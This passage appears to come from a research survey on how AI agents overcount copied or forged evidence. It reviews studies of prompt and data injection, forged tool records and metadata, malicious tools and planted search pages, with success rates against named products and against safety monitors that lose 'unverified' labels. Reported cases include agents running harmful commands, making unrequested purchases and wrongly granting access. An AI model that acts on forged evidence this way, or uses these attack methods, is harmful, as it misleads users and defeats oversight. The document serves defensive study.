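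Bara also puts a limit on what many reports can contain between them. If E is an evidence root and Y is any collection of reports produced from E alone, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Summaries and commentaries may make information in the original easier to find, but together they can't contain more information about the fact than the original did. In the supplier case, suppose the root is a statement by someone who would give the same bank details whether or not they were genuine. That statement carries no information about whether the details are genuine, so the right-hand side is zero, and the pages and documents that descend from the statement carry no information about it either.

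The bound holds only if no other information is added. A language model paraphrasing a report might correct it using knowledge from training, adding information that the report didn't contain. Bara therefore treats a model's parameters as a possible separate source of evidence.

### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Bara proves that no general method lets an agent recognise copied reports by reading them. For example, suppose two sources, each known to be right 70% of the time, give identical reports. The correct confidence is 0.845 if the reports are independent, but 0.700 if the second is a copy. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

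The least bad compromise is halfway between, at 0.772, which is wrong by 0.072 either way. For sources with accuracy p, the unavoidable error is

δ(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

Choosing at random between answers doesn't help, because the same lower bound applies to the average error. More reports raise that bound. With three, the correct answers are 0.700 and 0.927, so the error is at least 0.11.

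Despite the theorem, an agent can still judge sensibly if it knows how often such reports turn out to be copies. It can weight the two answers accordingly, as in the calculation with a 10% chance of planting. It will then be right on average over many cases, though still wrong about the case in front of it. To do better, it needs information from outside the reports about where they came from (their provenance).

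### What several reports from one root are worth

Reports with a shared origin should not always be counted as a single report. Three accountants who read the same long set of accounts may notice different things, and if one misreads a figure, the others may catch it. Bara accepts this objection to counting such reports as one and answers it by calculating how much the extra reports add.

Suppose a document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². The average of m readings then has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m. More readings shrink the second term and leave the first alone. Let ρ be the share of a single report's error variance that comes from the document, σ²/(σ² + ν²). The m reports are then worth as much as

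m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. If ρ is 0, they all count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. If ρ is 0.33, 32 reports are worth about 2.85 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 3. The formula is exact when errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated, and it's only a rough guide elsewhere.

The same division applies to the supplier's PDF. If the scan is blurred, a second copy helps the assistant read the account number correctly, but it doesn't help the assistant tell whether the notice is genuine, which is what matters for the payment.

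The opposite mistake is to assume that reports with different roots are independent. Two datasets can sample the same population, and two documents can rely on a third that nobody recorded. Bara adds that an attacker may be able to manufacture roots as well as reports, unless something outside the reports, such as authentication, limits who can create them. Even a perfect record of origins would not show whether the original statement was true.

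### Bara's experiment

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about companies' quarterly revenue. The companies were fictional so that the model couldn't draw on its training. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure, and the model had to work out the total. The memo's total differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount.

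A statistical formula then combined the model's estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it. In the first test, all the reports on a company came from one memo, but the formula treated them as independent. Over 300 companies, coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32. The interval kept shrinking as reports were added, but the estimate hardly improved. A formula that accounted for the shared memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

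In the second test, Bara fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. Under the assumption of independence, coverage was 0.400 when all 16 reports came from one memo. When each report had its own memo, coverage was 0.927, the same as for the formula that tracked origins. The overconfidence therefore came from counting reports from one memo as though they had come from several, not from the number of reports.

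The shared-memo formula still fell short of 95% coverage because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. Bara had estimated ρ at 0.33 from separate companies, assuming that reading errors were independent, but the correlation between them was about 0.72. Accounting for this correlation reduces the effective number of reports much further, so 32 readings of a memo are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. The corrected formula raised coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara calls that result exploratory because the failure of the simpler formula prompted the test, but the correction used no data from the 300 companies on which it was tested.

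Using different models as readers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so substantially more often when the models were individually accurate, or when they shared a developer or architecture. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents may also share a document collection or an upstream tool, in which case their three messages contain much less independent information than they appear to.

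The experiment was limited to one small model and one kind of synthetic document, and the errors in the memos were random, not chosen by an attacker. The model only wrote the reports, and a formula combined them. The fall to 0.263 therefore shows how much harm comes from assuming independence, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent would make that assumption when it reads several agreeing pages.

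### Wording is a poor guide to origin

Many systems remove near-duplicates before they combine documents, assuming that texts with a common origin will look alike. Bara tested one such method, which converts the explanation in each report to a list of numbers and groups reports whose numbers are similar. Each case had four reports, drawn from either one memo or four. Bara replaced the explanations with standard text in similar or different wording and left the estimates unchanged.

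Across 200 invented companies, changing the wording from similar to dissimilar raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method measured style and gave almost no information about origin.

Adjusting the method's similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. A loose threshold merged similarly worded reports from different memos, and a strict one separated differently worded reports from the same memo. At every threshold, at least one of these two error rates was 84.6% or higher.

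This test was deliberately hard because the replacement text had no connection with the memo behind it, whereas copied reports in ordinary use often share phrases. Bara doesn't conclude that every method based on wording must fail. But an attacker who writes all the sources also chooses how similar they look, so the test may be closer to a coordinated attack than to ordinary use.

### People also count the same evidence twice

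People often treat reports with a common source as independent, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) measured it by asking people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group of participants received information equivalent to the four separate estimates. The other group received A's estimate and three averages: A's estimate with B's, with C's and with D's.

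In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew how the reports were made, so they could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic. Anyone who just averaged the four reports would get about 9.9, because A's high estimate enters every one of them. (The true number in that round was 10, so the mistake happened to pay.)

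Enke and Zimmermann scored each person on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate ones. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, and people didn't improve over the ten rounds. People fell into two groups, a minority who corrected almost perfectly and a majority who corrected very little.

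In the version published in 2019, Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants had the necessary mathematical skills but approached the task wrongly once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and the underlying estimates greatly reduced their errors. In a simpler version of the task, the median participant made no error.

The mistake persisted when participants traded assets whose value equalled the unknown number. Prices were too high when the repeated estimate was high and too low when it was low. The effect also appeared in a more natural setting, where people read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth.

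A person who supervises an agent may make the same mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines their own information with an AI system's advice and wrongly treats the two as independent. The overlap already makes the advice less useful, and counting the shared information twice adds a further loss. For example, a finance manager who has seen the supplier's email may treat the assistant's recommendation as independent confirmation, even though it is based on the same email.

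Pointing out the overlap helped people, but it may not be enough for language models. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two studies showing that a model can recognise cues about a report's origin or reliability without using them. An agent might therefore identify a web page as a copy of an email and still count it as a second source.

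## Which signs of trust do agents rely on, and can they be forged?

Agents respond to the name on a source, the confidence of its wording, labels such as "unverified", and the records their own tools produce. An attacker can forge most of these signs. Others disappear by accident, because software that summarises or stores a claim often drops the words that showed it was doubtful.

Each of the three notices of new bank details comes with signs of trust. The email has a sender's name, the web page has an address, and the PDF is in a company folder. These signs can affect how much weight the accounts assistant gives each notice before it compares the three.

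### Familiar names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a source's name matters when the content stays the same. The researchers gave 12 models, most of them small, pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet in about half of its comparisons. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets and mostly ranked them in a similar order to one another, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak preferences.

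Some of these preferences are sensible. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now had the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

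Instructions worked better in a test where models chose between Amazon sellers. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller in 70% of cases, up from 48.4%. Models seem to follow instructions about what to look for better than instructions about what to ignore.

A name is easy to copy, and Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could impersonate trusted brands. Models usually favored an outlet's web address or social media handle about as much as its name when the two looked alike, but were less consistent when they differed. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on X. Models also treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years.

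These experiments measured which item a model selected, not whether it accepted a false claim, and they did not include an impostor's website. Models also learn little about a small supplier's reputation in training, so familiar names probably matter less for its bank details than for news. The next section covers the separate problem of fake signs of authority on web pages.

### Does a tool result carry special authority?

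An agent sometimes writes an unchecked guess into its notes. When a later session retrieves the note, it arrives as a tool result with a record number, so it looks like something the agent looked up. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether this change in format makes a model more likely to use a false claim.

Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code and varied the kind of message that contained it. Nothing in the conversation gave the right code.

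| Study | Where the wrong code appeared | Times the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | A tool result with added fields, including "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | A tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text in the user's message | 60 of 60 |

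In the first two studies, the user had asked the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result fulfilled that request. This made the comparison with the assistant's earlier statement uneven, so the studies may only seem to show that tool results have special authority.

In the third study, the user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. One then arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text, and Bronder varied which of them concerned the item in question. The model used the false record every time it arrived as plain text, so the tool-result format wasn't necessary, at least when the user had pointed to the record beforehand. The study can't show that the two formats are equally persuasive, because plain text reached 100% and a tool result couldn't have done better.

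Bronder also cautions against calling these responses gullible. The model had no evidence that the code was wrong, so giving it may have been the most direct way to complete the task. The numbers are also unstable, as the rate for tool results halved between the first two studies, which ran four days apart on a model with the same name.

Adding the label "unchecked", along with nine other new fields, gave no clear protection. The model still gave the wrong code about as often as before. When the record was right, it gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the added fields. Any of the other nine fields, rather than the label, could have caused this drop.

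### Confident wording

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compared the effects of a claim's source and its wording. In the main experiment, an agent decides whether to grant requests from Alice, an employee with view-only access, but the agent's memory describes her as an administrator. Kwon tested five models on several versions of this false claim, with 72 requests for each.

| How the memory presents the false claim | Share of requests wrongly granted |
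|---|---|
| As a plain fact | 81% on all five models |
| As a user's statement | 79% to 81% on four models, 47% on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| As an entry in an official "system of record" | 81% on all five |
| With "probably" | 0% to 40% |
| As a rumour | 0% on four models, 40% on GPT-4o-mini |
| As recorded but never verified | 0% to 1% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests. Kwon looked at individual requests and found that agents had granted every one within an administrator's authority and refused only those that required a higher rank.

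The forged official record was no more effective than a plain assertion, because the plain assertion already had its full effect. Wording that expressed doubt made much more difference than the source did. In a reverse test, the memory confidently understated Alice's rank, and all three models tested refused every legitimate request. This ruled out a general tendency to approve requests as the explanation. The source also made no difference in a second task, where the memory overstated a budget. Agents wrongly approved 38% of expenses whether the figure was given without a source, attributed to someone or falsely presented as official.

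The hedge "reportedly" had almost no effect. Four of the five models granted as many requests with it as they did for a plain fact, and Llama 3.1 70B granted 68%. The models' written reasons suggest two different failures. GPT-4o-mini and Llama ignored the hedge in their explanations for all 19 grants that Kwon examined from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the doubt in 18 of 19 but granted the requests anyway. GPT-5.4, a more capable model that Kwon tested separately, granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

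Kwon says that models obey confidence and not source. This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies tested different decisions. Khan and colleagues made models choose between two items with famous names and equal content, so the name could decide the choice. Kwon's agents had one relevant claim, with a generic attribution and nothing to compare it with. Names may matter mainly when an agent has to rank sources, and wording when it has to decide whether to act on a single claim. Neither study tested this explanation.

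### Memory that removes doubt

Software can add confident wording without an attacker's help. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short facts for later use. Kwon gave both products a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, phrased five different ways. Each time, both stored a confident statement that Alice was an administrator. A third system, which stored each message word for word, never did this. All four models that Kwon tried for writing mem0's facts removed the doubt in at least four of five cases.

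Zep, a different kind of memory that stores facts as a network and updates them over time, was only partly better. It did not turn a "probably" claim into a flat fact for any of 12 people, but it turned a rumour into a fact for 11 of them and dropped the attribution for all 12.

True statements can cause the same trouble once they are outdated. In one test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the agent never saw. Agents using mem0 then granted 69% of the requests, and those using LangMem granted 75%. When the correction came in the same conversation as the original remark, both products updated the record and the agents did not wrongly grant any requests.

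Kwon tried several remedies. Adding the tag "unverified" to mem0's record lowered wrongful grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped wrongful grants in the access task, but the agents then stopped making decisions and referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

The most effective change to the memory itself was instructing the product to keep the speaker's doubt when it wrote a fact. Wrongful grants fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that had been confident originally. Kwon calls this hygiene, not a defence, because an attacker can write a confident lie, which leaves no doubt to preserve. The instruction would help the accounts assistant if a colleague had said that the supplier "might" have changed banks, but not if the email stated the change as a fact.

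### When the label "unverified" gets lost

Large systems often divide work among several models. One proposes an action, another summarises the situation, and a safety monitor approves or refuses the action after reading the summary. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examines what happens if the summary includes the claim "this action is authorized" but omits the warning that nobody verified it.

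Hu tested 11 monitors on 40 actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Hu kept the action and the claim the same and changed only the note about verification. These are the approval rates for the five monitors that clearly responded to the warning.

| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no label | Claim marked verified |
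|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

The monitors treated a claim with no label almost the same as a verified one. So if a claim loses its "unverified" warning before reaching the monitor, an attacker gains little by also forging a "verified" label. The other six monitors approved between 65% and 100% of the actions even with the warning present. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when nobody claimed authorisation and 99% when someone did, even though the claim was explicitly marked as unverified.

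To create the unlabelled version, Hu removed both the word "unverified" and the words attributing the claim to another agent. A further test suggests that the explicit warning mattered more than the attribution. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when the note only attributed the claim of authorisation to the requester, compared with 16% when the note included the word "unverified". Like Kwon's agents, this monitor didn't treat the attribution as a reason for doubt.

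Ordinary summarisers and memory compressors often lose the warning. Hu examined 60 summaries and 250 compressed memory notes, using two other models to judge whether the warning's meaning had survived. Summarisers lost it in 10% to 13% of cases. Memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model.

Hu then connected a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor in a chain, and tested three different monitors. With the warning intact, the monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions. After the claim had passed through the chain and lost its warning, they approved between 57% and 81%. However, the monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of 16 harmless requests when the warning was present, and none when it was gone. The warning made them more cautious about everything but did not help them tell risky requests from harmless ones.

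A better summariser raised the share of notes that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but the two monitors that Hu tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summary tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end, where its connection to the claim was unclear. This fits Kwon's finding that doubt works better when it is stated inside a claim than in a tag beside it.

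Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation also had mixed results. The instruction removed the effect of the missing label on two Qwen models and increased it on a smaller one. It made Llama-3.1-8B reject many harmless requests even when their authorisation was verified. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as a separate piece of data that the monitor reads directly, but did not build such a system.

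Most of these monitors are small open models, and a company might use a much stronger one. The loss of warnings from summaries and memory may matter more than the exact approval rates, because even a perfect monitor can't use a warning that has been lost.

### Forged records

Agents also rely on metadata, the information that ordinary software attaches to content, such as the sender of an email or the author of a comment. Software can make metadata reliable, but only if the agent reads the right field. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an incident in which someone changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner and gained full control of the agent in a new channel. Its remedy is to have the agent's framework write the sender's identity into a separate block and to instruct the model to trust only that block.

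But a model may mistake part of an attacker's text for the framework's metadata. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can cause this by controlling only the body of an email or comment. The agent continues to do what the user asked, but with false information about who wrote something or what a tool returned. The planted text contains no command to do a different task.

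The researchers first tested six models outside an agent. They asked them simple questions about emails, calendars, code discussions and web pages, and counted how often a model returned the attacker's data instead of the genuine data.

| Model | Success on structured data (JSON) | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
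| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Tools often return information as JSON, a format made of named fields. Without an attack, the models correctly answered at least 81% of the questions about JSON and at least 97% of those about web pages, so general confusion about the formats can't explain most of the failures. The web results probably come from a small set of attacks, since every rate in that column is a multiple of one-fifteenth.

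Choi and colleagues also demonstrated three kinds of forgery against real products:

- False identifiers for parts of a web page made Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click on something the user hadn't chosen. In one example, an agent that was only meant to summarise reviews bought the product.
- A false author and role made Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI treat a stranger's comment as a project maintainer's advice and run a harmful command on the user's computer.
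- A false record of a tool call made the same three programming agents accept a harmful change to a project. They treated the review of the code as already done, although they had never opened it.

The last case particularly matters for an agent that tries to corroborate what it reads, because its history may contain a record of a check that never happened, with a result the attacker wrote.

Asking a person to approve each action gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying what it was about to click on. The programming agents based their explanations on the forged records, so a harmful action looked reasonable to the person approving it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared.

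### How existing defences handled forged records

The researchers next ran 108 of these forged-record attacks and 935 conventional attacks that plant instructions on an agent with GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. With no added defence, the planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forged records 49.1%. A low attack success rate on the usual prompt injection tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists false metadata.

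| Added defence | What it does | Success of forged records |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks another model whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before the agent reads outside content | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Adds an unpredictable code to the names of genuine fields | 28.7% |
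| CaMeL without policies | Keeps untrusted content away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with fixed rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of them for human review but identified the false data as the reason only once. AlignmentCheck tests whether the agent's actions match the user's request, and they still match in these attacks.

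Only the strict form of CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 86.5% without a defence, a loss few companies would accept. Choi and colleagues attribute the normal version's failure partly to a bug that dropped the labels on untrusted data, so a corrected version might do better.

Random codes interfered much less with the agent's work, and it still completed 83.3% of its tasks. An attacker can't easily imitate a genuine field without knowing its code. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser already used random identifiers for parts of a page, and the attack on web pages failed against it. The codes helped less when an agent used a whole list at once, for example to add up transactions, because it included the false entry despite the wrong code.

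The same weakness could affect the identity block in *Caging the Agents*, since the model still has to tell the real block from an imitation. Choi and colleagues didn't test that design, but their results suggest that it is safest to check a sender's identity in software outside the model.

### Tools that change what other tools report

Even a genuine tool result may not contain what the named tool found. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) examines what a malicious tool can do to the legitimate tools around it. The attacker needs more access than in most of the attacks above, because someone must have added the malicious tool to the agent's collection. The researchers consider this realistic because developers often import tools in bundles from public libraries that do little vetting.

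Researchers built an automatic tester and ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. A malicious tool could insert itself immediately before or after 50 of the tools (75%). It could collect data connected with 48 of them (72%) and alter the input or results of 45 (68%). In one run, the malicious tool changed a request for Netflix's share price into a request for Nike's.

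These percentages are shares of tools, not of attempts. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five runs, with the malicious tool placed before or after it. In a smaller test with ten of the tools, the attack altered the results in 17.6% of attempts when the malicious tool came first and 40.7% when it came second.

Insertion before the honest tool succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues think that stronger models are more vulnerable because they better understand how two tools could work together. That's plausible, but GPT-4o also wrote the malicious tools, which might explain some of its higher rate.

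Four earlier defences, including an injection detector and a filter for unnecessary tools, had no clear effect. With these defences in place, attacks that altered tool results succeeded 11% to 20% of the time when the malicious tool came first, and 29% to 47% when it came second. Many defences look for output that doesn't belong in the task, so they can miss a slightly wrong share price.

### What one reliable source can do

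In Kwon's access experiment, letting the agent consult a staff directory that gave Alice's true rank worked better than any warning. With the directory, all three models in this test refused every request that Alice had no right to make and granted the legitimate ones, without referring any to a person. They followed the directory even when the false memory was worded confidently and had no warning attached.

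Bronder saw a similar result in a separate run that gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for checking the colour codes. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a planted wrong code in 96 opportunities. Other parts of the set-up had also changed, so the run doesn't measure the effect of the tool alone, but it does show a current model using a reliable check when one was free and easy to find.

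Both researchers made sure that the extra source was correct. Kwon states that the result doesn't show what would happen if the directory were outdated or poisoned. The remedy works only if the attacker can't write to the directory and someone keeps it current. If the attacker controls both the memory and the directory, agreement between them isn't evidence that either is correct.

Protecting the directory's contents is not enough, because its answer must also reach the model unchanged. Choi and colleagues forged records of tool calls, and Li and colleagues altered the reports of legitimate tools. The agent also has to recognise which source is the real authority. Kwon presented the directory as authoritative, but the same models had followed a forged "system of record" when they had nothing to compare it with. Kwon didn't test a conflict between a real directory and a false one.

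A suitable source for the supplier's bank details would be a register that neither outsiders nor the accounts assistant can edit. If the assistant could edit the register, one deceptive email might lead it to enter the new account number there, and the next time it checked, the register would match the email.

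## Do more agreeing web pages make a search agent endorse a false claim?

Adding agreeing pages usually makes a search agent more likely to endorse a false claim, although some models resist almost every attempt. In the most detailed experiment, one planted page persuaded Google's Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time, and three distinct pages did so 77% of the time. Agreement may not explain the whole increase, because three pages also give an attacker three chances to be convincing and can displace honest pages that the agent would otherwise see.

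### The SearchGEO experiment

A search agent finds web pages, reads some of them and combines what it finds into an answer, often a recommendation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted pages corrupt those recommendations. Their test, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will mention them.

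The researchers gave 13 models the same 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. For each question, they chose an invented product or service and a false claim in its favour, for example that a certain supplement controls blood sugar. The agent used a search program that returned up to ten saved Google results, with some replaced by planted entries. A single planted entry appeared first, and a set of three took the first three places. If a later search differed enough from the original question, the program returned live results without planted entries.

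An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. Each model also answered all 44 questions without any planted entries, and none recommended an invented product in these 572 runs, so the planted text must have caused the successes in the other runs.

| What the attacker planted | What it tests | Average success | Range across models |
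|---|---|---|---|
| A command hidden from human readers | Whether the agent obeys it | 0.3% | 0–2.3% |
| A false statement hidden in the same way | Whether the agent accepts it as evidence | 2.4% | 0–18.2% |
| A search summary that doesn't match its page | Whether the agent trusts the summary without checking | 1.2% | 0–4.5% |
| One forged authority | Whether an official appearance is enough | 14.2% | 0–27.3% |
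| Three apparently independent sources | Whether the agent takes agreement for corroboration | 24.8% | 0–72.7% |
| A chain of three sources, with later ones citing earlier ones | Whether the agent counts dependent sources separately | 37.2% | 0–75.0% |

The hidden commands almost never worked. Chen and colleagues think this is because safety training concentrates on instructions, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. The more successful attacks presented false evidence without instructions and left the model to draw its own conclusion.

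Surprisingly, the citation chain was at least as effective as three agreeing sources on every model outside the Gemini family. The agreeing sources don't mention one another, so they look more independent than the chain, whose later sources openly cite the first. An attentive reader could see that everything in the chain relies on the same evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend something unfamiliar only when it has the backing of an authority as well as agreement among sources. On Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, three agreeing sources were slightly less effective than a single forged authority.

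Averaged over all six kinds of attack, success rates ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini seemed to resist in different ways. Claude often remarked that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Frequent searching doesn't guarantee resistance, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per question and still endorsed the invented product in 9.1% of cases.

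The effect also varied by subject. With three agreeing sources, agents endorsed the false claim 42.0% of the time on legal questions and 38.5% on consumer IT, but only 10.5% on finance and 8.4% on health.

### More agreement or more chances?

The averages in the table can't isolate the effect of agreement, because they compare one forged authority page with three agreeing sources. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the number of planted entries in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. It rose similarly for the citation chain. Repeating one authoritative source two or three times made little difference.

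They conclude that the diversity of sources drives the attack's success. But success could rise this much even if the agent never compared sources. If each page independently had a 39% chance of persuading the agent, at least one of two pages would succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of three would succeed 77% of the time. The measured rates are no higher. Agreement may still have contributed, because independent chances would produce a smaller increase if some questions were much harder than others. Repeating the same text didn't raise the success rate, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a second copy gives the agent no new reason to be persuaded.

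The position of the planted pages had no statistically significant effect. Three distinct sources succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With 44 questions per position, however, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

A second experiment gives better evidence that several pages together can fool a model more often than their separate chances would predict. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026; a different Chen) collected ten real search results for each of 225 products. They replaced the leading brand's name in some of the pages with an invented brand, then asked 12 models for a recommendation based on the ten pages. In a test of six open models, one altered page fooled the two weakest 27% of the time when it was in first place, but only 1% to 4% of the time in a lower position. If the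 pages' chances were separate, altering the top three would fool these models about a third of the time. The highest rates measured with the top three pages altered were 73.3% and 73.8%.

Even this doesn't prove that agreement persuaded the models, because each alteration also removed a page's main mention of the real brand. Altering the first three pages gave the invented brand three prominent mentions and took three away from the real one.

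Other studies have varied the wording and the number of publishers separately. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test in which models judged false claims about invented people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical reports and 100% after three reports in different words. Phi-4, a model small enough to run locally, accepted 33% after one report and 96% after three identical ones.

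Repetition mattered much more here than in SearchGEO, possibly because SearchGEO's agent also had several honest results to read. When the experimenters added a note that the reports were all reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, but the two local models ignored the note. A real attacker would not add such a note.

Boots always showed a model three reports and varied only whether they came from one publisher or several. The model claimed to have verified an unsupported statement 75.0% of the time with one publisher and 78.3% with several, which is not a clear difference. The model was already wrong so often with one publisher that any added effect would have been hard to see. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated social network, had the same problem. Agents accepted a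 false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% when five or more were.

### Copies can end the search early

Agreeing pages can also mislead an agent by keeping it from reading anything else. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, leaving the passage with the right answer in place. Their agents could search up to four times and saw three passages per search. Many of the questions required them to look up one fact before they could find another.

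One copy changed 29% to 48% of previously correct answers to the false one, depending on the model, and eight copies changed 58% to 66%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched to the false answer about as often as the 7-billion-parameter version.

Yang and colleagues then checked how often each agent found the passage with the right answer. This fell from 53–72% of runs with one copy to 20–31% with eight. When the agents did find it, they adopted the false answer about equally often, in 27–39% of runs with one copy and 25–34% with eight. The extra copies seem to have worked mainly by filling the top results, after which the agent stopped searching. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that finds the right passage despite eight copies may be working on an easier question.

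Training can make search agents more likely to adopt a false answer. Developers often reward agents for correct answers on collections without planted pages, where stopping at the first passage that states an answer is efficient. Search-R1, an agent trained this way, adopted the false answer four to five percentage points more often than the model it was built from. When Yang and colleagues trained agents to continue past the copies, the rate at which they adopted the false answer with eight copies fell to between 29% and 31%.

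Crowding out probably matters less in SearchGEO, where three planted entries usually left seven honest ones in view. But it could easily affect the accounts assistant. If three notices with the same bank details make the question look settled, the assistant may never open the register that would contradict them.

### Answers that shift without a full endorsement

Some of SearchGEO's failed attacks still changed the answer. A judging model scored each answer from 0 (full agreement with a reliable reference answer) to 1 (complete adoption of the attacker's claim). Chen and colleagues subtracted the score of the same agent's clean answer to the same question, and counted a partial shift when the agent didn't endorse the product but the difference was at least 0.3.

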